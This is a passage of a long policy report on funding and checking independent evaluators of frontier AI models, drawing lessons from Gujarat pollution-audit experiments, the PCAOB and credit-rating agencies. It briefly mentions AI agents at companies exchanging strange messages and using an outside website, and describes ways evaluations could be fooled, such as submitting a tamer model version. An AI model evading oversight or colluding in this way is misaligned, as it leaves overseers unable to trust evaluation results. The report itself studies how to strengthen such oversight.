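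They also propose giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. This looks like the best answer to Anthropic's redactions. The EU AI Office, for example, could read the evidence without publishing anything that helps a competitor. The evaluator would then depend less on the company's consent to share the details outside it.

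Evaluators have started to set their own standards. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The group's standard is called AEF-1. If enough evaluators insist on the same minimum terms, a developer can't use one evaluator's weaker terms to bargain with another, but it can still hire one that hasn't joined. The standard would have more force if a law or a large customer accepted only evaluations that met it.

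#### AVERI and the shortage of auditors

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, worked at OpenAI for seven years. Alongside the paper, he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that researches auditing standards and argues for their adoption. AVERI doesn't intend to do audits itself, which is sensible because an institute that sold audits under its own rules would have a conflict of interest.

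By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn. The full $13 million works out to about $464,000 per person per year. That is very close to the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISSI, so skilled oversight seems to cost about the same per person inside and outside government.

AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they aren't executives. Brundage says these people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, but many current employees own shares whose value could fall after a bad audit, so METR's ban is the safer rule. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and would benefit if audits became common. That doesn't necessarily give it a reason to want lenient audits, though it might prefer standards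 that suit its products. The paper also has authors from METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from the system it recommends. These authors have relevant experience, so the potential gain is a reason to examine the recommendations closely but not to dismiss them.

Demand for auditors is about to rise because the developers that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire some. Kahn notes that few people have both the technical and governance skills the work needs. Brundage suggests mixed teams, with staff from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety non-profits and universities. Such teams would help with reviews of governance records and security, but less with an investigation like METR's, in which the hard part was interpreting thousands of strange messages between AI agents.

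### Pooling developers' money

Philanthropy may not be enough if every frontier developer needs regular audits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The largest companies were then spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Five such contributors would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, enough to pay for several organisations the size of METR.

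If the charge were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing would pay much less than one that builds its own data centres. Basing it on total computing spending would be fairer. At the same rate, the $856 billion computing bill that OpenAI showed investors in July would yield $428 million over the life of the plan.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the new fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of just over $10 million, created in October 2023 with money from the four founding developers and several philanthropists. The whole pool is about equal to one year of CAISSI's budget. It has mostly paid for research and new tests, so its record offers little evidence of how a pool would work if its grantees had to judge the contributors.

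The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. It announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the developers' own association, took over. Koivula and Tlaie had wanted to copy the safeguard of an independent administrator, but the fund lost it without any apparent scandal or ill intent. The December 2025 announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" for choosing among more than 100 proposals but doesn't name the reviewers. A pool for real audits would need a rule that someone other than the contributors takes over if the administrator fails.

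A pool run by the industry protects an evaluator that criticises one company but exposes it if it criticises the whole industry. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year by assessing five developers. If each developer hires it directly for $2 million, a harsh report on one of them puts a fifth of its income at risk. If the five run a pool together, the criticised company has to persuade its rivals to drop the evaluator, and they may be happy to see a competitor embarrassed. But a finding that makes all five look bad, such as METR's warning in May about agents inside AI companies, puts the whole $10 million at risk.

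An independent administrator would mostly solve this if contributions were compulsory. If they were voluntary, developers could still withhold money from a fund whose evaluators they disliked, and a careless developer might never join. A legal levy with a fixed formula, like the EU's charge on online platforms, would remove both problems. A board with members from several backgrounds serving fixed terms looks better for allocating the money than officials or companies alone, partly because a government agency might favour evaluators who don't embarrass ministers.

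Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators who work with a single developer, so that neither side gets too comfortable with the other. This is good practice where there are many competent firms to choose from. But few people can do the deepest investigations, so rotation could replace a team that knows a developer's systems with one that has to start again. The fund may therefore have to spend its first few years training evaluators.

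Even a perfectly designed pool would leave METR's position at OpenAI almost unchanged, because METR already had independent funding. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need enough access and a protected way to report interference, and they want sanctions for companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund can't impose serious sanctions. The levy would have to come with a legal right of access, so that an evaluator who published unwelcome findings could still return the following year.

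## Two field experiments on pollution inspection in Gujarat

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to choose and pay the checkers for AI, an arrangement that has already been tried with factories. From 2009 to 2011, four economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat ran two randomised experiments side by side. One changed who chose and paid private auditors. The other roughly doubled the number of visits by government inspectors. Together they tested whether oversight needs better incentives or just more inspections. There is strong evidence that better incentives made auditors far more honest, and weaker evidence that they reduced pollution. The extra visits achieved little.

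### Auditors chosen by the factories

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the Board's inspections weren't working and also required yearly audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured what the plant discharged into air and water, and sent the results to the plant and the Board.

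Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the auditors weren't doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees ($800) at a typical textile factory. The Board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a token review. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the Board ignored them.

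The first experiment covered all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 233 of these plants, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
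4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at some of the 240 plants in the control group, whose auditors didn't expect them. The readings for particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, stand out.

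| Share of particulate readings | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Control plants, just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed plants, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

The auditors were evidently making numbers up. If plants had produced the cluster just below the limit by carefully keeping to it, the backchecks would have found the same cluster. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%.

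In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at the reformed plants than at the others. The firms already knew how to do an honest audit, so better training would have achieved very little.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the control group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off power in less than 10% of its actions against plants up to 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% of its actions against plants more than ten times over.

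The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and it depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. Giving the most extreme readings less weight reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had bad records. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but the costs include only part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

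### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and backchecks. They had too few plants to test each change on its own.

The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the reformed plants, but not in the control group. This is good evidence that the bonus helped, but it isn't experimental, because nobody chose at random which auditors would get the bonus. Backchecks may also work by themselves, since auditors who had recently had a surprise backcheck at a control plant became more accurate at other control plants.

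Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than plants had been paying, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work cost an auditor 26,000 more than making up the readings. On average, honest auditing at the new fee was therefore no more profitable than making up readings had been at the old one. The higher fee meant auditors could afford to do the work, and the other changes gave them a reason to do it.

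Each change probably also depended on the others to work. Without backchecks, an auditor on a generous fixed fee could keep the money without doing the work, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business, even with some backchecks. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. This reasoning is convincing, but it is economic theory, and the experiment didn't test it.

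### Doubling the inspections

The second experiment covered 960 plants, including the 473 in the first. For a random half of them, the Board roughly doubled its inspection rate, bringing it closer to the legal minimum. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, and the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were getting them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance improved only slightly.

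The table compares the two experiments. The figures for inspections come from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) and are for plants that hadn't also received a letter reminding them of the rules. The letter had no significant effect either.

| Effect at the end of the study (± one standard error) | Audit reform | Doubled inspections |
|---|---|---|
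| Average pollution, in standard deviations | −0.21 ± 0.10 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| Share of readings within the limit, in percentage points | +2.7 ± 2.7 | +2.5 ± 2.4 |

The audit reform looks better on average pollution, but the gap of about 0.2 has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so it could be chance. The two are practically the same on the share of readings within the limit. The experiments therefore don't prove that incentives matter more than inspectors. However, the 80% fall in false reports is far too large to be chance.

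Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same economists, explains why the extra visits did so little. Nearly all the plants had installed the required equipment, and it worked well when they ran it. But the Board punished only the worst polluters, and it was already visiting many of them often. The extra visits found many more plants slightly over the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. If one plant in 20 is dirty enough to risk closure, 95 of every 100 random visits go to plants that are unlikely to be punished.

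The experiment therefore tested a rather wasteful way of adding inspections. When the Board chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In Duflo and colleagues' model of these decisions, inspections that the Board targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Extra inspectors might have reduced pollution considerably more if the Board had chosen where to send them.

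Even targeted visits have limits, since each lasts about half an hour and regulators have to judge a plant's whole year from a couple of them. The economists compare closing a few of the worst plants to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. They suggest continuous monitoring instead, with milder but more certain penalties.

### What happened afterwards

Gujarat adopted much of the audit reform in 2015. The Board's new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and rechecking of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019) adds that auditors now receive a predetermined fee, and that the findings informed discussions in other Indian states and at the US Environmental Protection Agency. J-PAL is a research network that took part in the study and 3ie helped fund it, so both have reason to emphasise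 its influence. The reform's adoption also doesn't show that the result was replicated. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade over time, for example if the backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for certifying private environmental auditors (Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*). The rules assign auditors at random (Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025) and bar them from projects where they have personal or financial links (Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But they left fees and the method of random assignment to later guidelines (Corporate Affairs Bulletin's *Environment Audit Rules,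 2025*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators. That seems right if the parts of the reform depend on each other.

The closest follow-up is a market in pollution permits in Surat, which three of the four economists helped set up as another randomised trial. Pande and Ryan (2023), in *Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, report that plants in the market emitted 20–30% less particulate matter than those outside it. Better measurement alone doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers had monthly emissions figures for both groups. Plants in the market also had to hold permits for their emissions.

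The direction of the audit experiment's result was predictable, but its size wasn't. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the experiment hardly needed doing and called the old system a straw man, since auditors paid by the factories would obviously be worse than independent ones, and some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. But AI developers still choose most of their outside evaluators, so the old Gujarat system isn't a straw man for AI.

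### Backchecking an AI evaluation

Backchecks were simple in Gujarat because the factory stayed in place and both teams measured the same pollutants in the same way. In the nearest AI equivalent, a second team would rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, settings and tools. A model's answers vary between runs, so the team would have to repeat each test several times. This is cheap for automated tests. A team with access to AISI's hardest network could repeat the GPT-6.2 Astra runs there for about $2,000.

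Reruns would catch an evaluator who invented scores, but not one who chose an easy test or stopped looking too soon, which is probably the greater risk with AI. To catch that, the second team would have to search for faults itself, and a disagreement between the teams would be hard to interpret. If two honest and competent teams each have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw, there is a 25% chance that the first misses it and the second finds it. Gujarat's bonus formula would then penalize the first team for bad luck.

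Another way to check evaluators is to plant a fault and see whether they report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract of this kind, though backchecks were a good substitute for it in Gujarat. Planting faults might suit AI better than factories, since a model is easy to copy and someone could train a known flaw into one copy. An evaluator who didn't know which copy had the flaw would have to search all of them properly. The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score wouldn't be strong evidence that an evaluator can find flaws nobody knows about.

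The second team would also have to check that the developer hadn't swapped the model. Pande and Ryan describe a study of Mexico City's smog checks, where test centres used clean "donor" cars to get certificates for dirty ones. The study estimated that about 10% of tests on cars at least ten years old were fraudulent. An AI developer could submit a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Once a model is on the market, evaluators can check for this by buying access through an ordinary customer account, without warning the developer. That wouldn't let them test the model with its safeguards off, or test models the developer uses only internally.

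#### Too few developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while there are perhaps eight frontier developers. The estimate of the audit reform's effect on pollution rests on about 236 plants, the ones that weren't also getting extra inspections. With eight developers and everything else equal, its standard error would rise from about 0.10 to

0.10 × √(236 / 8) ≈ 0.54,

or more than twice the effect itself. An experiment that assigned evaluators to individual tests or models would have a larger sample, but the results for one company's models wouldn't be fully independent of each other.

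Random assignment could still stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, even if nobody could measure the benefit precisely. But if only three teams can do the deepest investigations, a developer can stay on good terms with all three. The backcheckers would also come from this small group and often know the people they were checking. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as they would with frontier developers.

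#### Secrecy

A factory can't easily stop a second team from measuring its chimney again, but a developer can make an AI test impossible to repeat. METR ran into this problem with the model that OpenAI said it had deactivated, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking METR's conclusions in that case. Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. Every extra team could leak information, and each repeat of a secret test risks exposing its questions.

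Requiring developers to keep an unchanged copy of every model they test, along with the test records, would solve part of this problem at little cost. The second team could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, and publish only whether it reached the same result. In the EU, the AI Office could already order something similar under its power to appoint independent experts.

#### Penalties and extra inspections

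Gujarat's Board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about 10% of the plants in the audit study had lost a utility connection in the year before the study began. Neither AISI nor the US government's testing centre has any comparable power. Backchecks would probably make AI evaluations in Britain and America more honest, but developers would have much less reason than Gujarat's plants to fix the problems they found.

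The inspection result may not apply as well to AI. Extra random visits were a poor use of time in Gujarat because the Board already had a fair idea of who the worst polluters were. AI overseers often don't know where to look. For example, it was outside researchers who found the German website that OpenAI's agents had been using. Random checks of the records that agents leave inside a company could therefore be more useful than random factory visits were, as long as someone has the right to see them.

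## Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies

Large companies hire the auditors who check their accounts, just as Gujarat's factories hired their own auditors. Companies that borrow by selling bonds usually pay for the credit ratings that tell investors how risky the bonds are. Both industries failed badly in public, the auditors in the Enron scandal of 2001 and the rating agencies in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Congress then gave American auditors a well-funded overseer, but left the rating agencies' payment model mostly as it was. Supporters of outside AI audits can therefore cite the reform of financial auditing, while sceptics can cite the rating agencies.

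### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, hid debts and inflated its profits, partly through partnerships that its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it lowered the profits it had reported for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and within a month it was bankrupt. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

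These fees were less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit had only one client that big, and his career depended on keeping it. Andersen's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the audit team overrode them. When Enron complained about one of the experts, Andersen took him off the account. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept the client.

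Andersen had therefore found at least some of the faults but failed at the third step, reporting them. The same could happen at an AI evaluator with 50 clients if one team's pay depends on one developer. An evaluator's customer list is weak evidence of its independence unless we also know roughly how it pays and promotes its staff.

Arthur Andersen employees shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen's collapse left four big audit firms, and prosecutors have been reluctant to destroy another. When KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial. Even fewer evaluators can do the most in-depth work on AI, so a threat to ban one of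 them wouldn't be very credible.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously in July 2002, weeks after a second huge fraud came to light at WorldCom, another Andersen client. The Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients. It also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand it over after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the executives whose figures are being audited, now hires and pays the auditor.

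The company still pays its auditor. The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker than the Enron story suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. The audit committee looks like the better idea for AI. Independent directors, rather than the managers who want to release the model, could choose a developer's outside evaluators. This would cost almost nothing, but directors also care about the share price.

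The Act's biggest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and punishes them for bad work. The PCAOB is technically a private body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints its members and approves its budget.

A levy on listed companies and broker-dealers provides most of the PCAOB's money. Listed companies pay roughly in proportion to their stock-market value, for a total of $280.3 million in 2026 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). In a PCAOB statement, board member Kara Stein put the value of the US stock market at more than $67 trillion, so the average charge is about $4 for every $1 million of value. A company worth $10 billion would pay around $42,000. The companies that need audits pay the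 levy, rather than the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects, so an audit firm can't threaten to withhold funding.

The Act also requires the PCAOB to pay salaries comparable to those in the private sector. From 2009 to 2025 its chair earned $672,676 a year and the other four members $546,891 each, above the US president's $400,000. The high pay was partly meant to attract people with private-sector auditing experience, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026).

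The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, about 36 times that of the US government's AI testing centre. The PCAOB expects to end the year with 817 staff, so its budget per person is about $443,000, close to the earlier estimates for CAISSI and AVERI. More than 500 of the staff are inspectors, who cover 220 to 230 audit firms and over 900 audits in a typical year. An AI overseer with the same budget would need a levy of about 0.35% on the combined spending of Anthropic (at its third-quarter rate) and OpenAI (at its 2025 rate).

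### The inspection record

Inspectors pick a sample of each firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and review the auditor's files. They record a serious deficiency if the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The accounts may still be right, just as an AI model may be safe even if its evaluator did a poor job. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms.

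| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the Big Four, fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the improvement in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He puts the odds that the last fall was due to chance at 1 in 14,000, and suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some findings.

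A firm sees a draft of its inspection report and can ask the PCAOB to change it, and the law keeps this process secret. A year earlier, the reports for all the Big Four firms had carried the same date. This time EY's came 62 days after Deloitte's and KPMG's, and EY had improved the most. The PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY. Kramer admits that he is speculating, and favouritism towards the Big Four is a less complete explanation because two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved a lot. But more lenient inspections of all firms would produce the same pattern, as would a different choice of audits to inspect.

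The longer record is also a reason to treat the rate with caution. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, and it reached 26% in 2022. It's hard to believe that these firms became twice as careless in two years and then three times as careful in the next two, so some of the change probably came from the inspectors. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. A second team of inspectors could recheck a random sample of the files, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

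Academic studies are better evidence because they don't rely on the inspectors' own scores. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the fact that oversight started at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. After it started, share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Because the start dates varied, a general change in the market is unlikely to explain the result. But the study measures investors' trust, which could in principle have been misplaced.

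*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating earnings. Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the study comes close to testing what an AI overseer would want to know, which is whether inspecting auditors makes them more likely to report bad news.

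Why auditors respond is less certain. Hanlon and Shroff (2022), in *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries. Most thought that auditors often changed their methods after an inspection, and the inspectors thought auditors did so to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Inspectors would like to think that their work matters, but *Auditing the auditors*, a comparison across countries from Amsterdam Business School, supports their view. It reports that new oversight boards improved audits, with some evidence that publishing findings and enforcing the rules were among the reasons. If publishing findings does matter, CAISSI may lose more influence by halting public reports than it does from having a small budget.

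### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The bill would have replaced the levy that funds the PCAOB with taxpayers' money, according to CFO Dive. A Senate draft would also have stopped the SEC from using transaction fees to pay for the extra staff (Bloomberg Government, *Senate GOP Plan Erases Audit Board, Curbs SEC Oversight Fees*, 2025).

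The PCAOB, a funded overseer that was more than 20 years old and had started with nearly unanimous support, was nearly closed. It survived because the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled in June that closing it was a change of policy, not of budget, so the provision would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority (Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*).

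The SEC could change the PCAOB without Congress. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, to resign in July 2025, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members. The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026. The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 12% below the 2025 level, but the SEC still has to accept it (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

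Enforcement fell much faster than the budget. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties for such cases came under Williams. The PCAOB had its full budget throughout 2025 and didn't spend all of it, so lack of money can't explain the drop. An outgoing chair may hurry to finish cases and an acting chair may wait for a successor, which would exaggerate the contrast, but leadership still seems to have mattered much more than funding.

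There was a reasonable case for some cuts. The PCAOB's budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and one outgoing board member pointed out that it had spent an average of 7% less than budgeted since 2018. Atkins said the levy functions as a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He has a point, since companies can't refuse to pay and an overseer with guaranteed income has little reason to economise.

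The cut to board members' pay is harder to justify as a saving, because all five cuts together save roughly $1.3 million a year, or 0.4% of the budget. The chair's salary fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other four members' salaries fell by 42%, to about $317,000. Stein worried that the PCAOB would struggle to keep skilled staff and attract good leaders, and said the effects might take years to appear.

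Other changes since then are mixed. The PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). But in November 2026 it set up five specialised enforcement units (PCAOB, 2026, *All Updates and News Releases*).

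The levy protected the PCAOB from the kind of stalled spending bill that has kept CAISSI at $10 million, but not from the officials who approve its budget and appoint its board. A body funded by an AI levy would need a minimum budget set in law and board members with fixed terms who could be removed only for a stated cause. Congress could repeal those protections too, but it would have to do so openly.

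### Shopping for a rating

Until the 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings by subscription. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Issuers want high ratings because higher ratings lower the interest they pay. They can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gives the most favorable opinion, a practice known as rating shopping.

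Shopping distorts ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a B. Each agency rates it independently and has a 50% chance of getting it right, a 25% chance of saying A and a 25% chance of saying C. If the issuer asks n agencies and publishes only the best rating, the chance that the published rating is too high is

1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

| Agencies asked | Published rating too high | Published rating too low |
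|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 58% | 2% |
| 5 | 76% | 0.1% |

Nobody has lied, and each agency's ratings are right on average. An agency can then make things worse by rating a little more generously than its rivals to win more business.

Issuers benefit from shopping for ratings only if agencies disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that honest raters differ more over complicated products, so ratings of those products become more inflated. This fits the financial crisis, when banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities that were hard to value. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006. The agencies had also been badly wrong about house prices, so the payment model isn't solely to blame.

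AI models are more like those mortgage securities than ordinary bonds, because competent evaluators can easily disagree about whether a model is safe, and a developer can choose which outside results to put in its system card. One inexpensive remedy would be for developers to register every outside evaluation before it starts, so that readers would at least know how many results were missing.

### Who pays the raters

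The best test of whether ratings depend on who pays comes from the four years when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P started charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greatest, on bonds that would bring larger fees or were of lower quality.

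Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The Impact of Issuer-Pay on Corporate Bond Rating Properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same switch and found that ratings became more informative, probably because issuers tell more to an agency they have hired. This is a serious argument for client-pays arrangements in AI too, since developers control access, though a legal right can provide access without a contract. But *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, downgraded companies heading for default sooner than issuer-paid Moody's did.

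Politicians often propose more competition as the remedy. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency that issuers pay. Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They argued that the industries where Fitch grew differed in other ways, and they found no effect on ratings after controlling for those differences.

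Rating agencies paid by the companies they rate seem to do better work when they compete with an agency paid by someone else. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its real risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering it. The result isn't conclusive, because Egan-Jones may have chosen companies that were about to become easier to rate. But it suggests that a few evaluators with independent funding, such as METR, could improve the work of the many that developers pay, because publishing a lenient report is riskier when another evaluator may publish a stricter one.

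### Why nobody assigns the raters

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from shopping for the first rating of each complicated security. The issuer would still have paid the rating agency, but a board made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency, either at random or based on its record, much as Gujarat later assigned auditors to factories.

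The final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, instead required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then set up an assignment system if it thought one "necessary or appropriate". The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never proposed a rule.

Some of the objections had merit. Investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee, and an agency assured of work might stop trying to improve. Defaults on highly rated securities are also rare in normal times, so a board would need years to learn which agencies were accurate. But these problems don't fully explain why the SEC didn't adopt the plan. The agencies opposed it, the SEC had dozens of other Dodd-Frank rules to write, and the law let the SEC do nothing without rejecting the idea. Lawmakers who want a pool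 to assign AI evaluators should put the system and its starting date in the law itself.

### Standards, liability and demand

Auditing was easier to reform than credit rating, partly because it already had common standards. An inspector can compare an audit file with detailed written rules and say what is missing. A credit rating is a forecast, and an agency can defend almost any forecast as an honest opinion. AI safety is in between, because evaluators have begun to agree on terms of access and levels of assurance, but nobody has an agreed standard for how safe a model should be.

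Auditors are also liable to investors. If a company sells shares using false accounts, investors can sue the auditor, which then has to show that it did reasonable work. Rating agencies were exempt from this liability until Dodd-Frank removed the exemption in July 2010. They responded by refusing to let issuers include ratings in their offer documents. SEC rules required those ratings for many securities backed by loans, so issuers couldn't sell the securities, and the SEC suspended the requirement within days. AI evaluators would probably refuse too if they faced unlimited claims, since most have far less money than Moody's. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance, might keep them in business while still penalising careless work.

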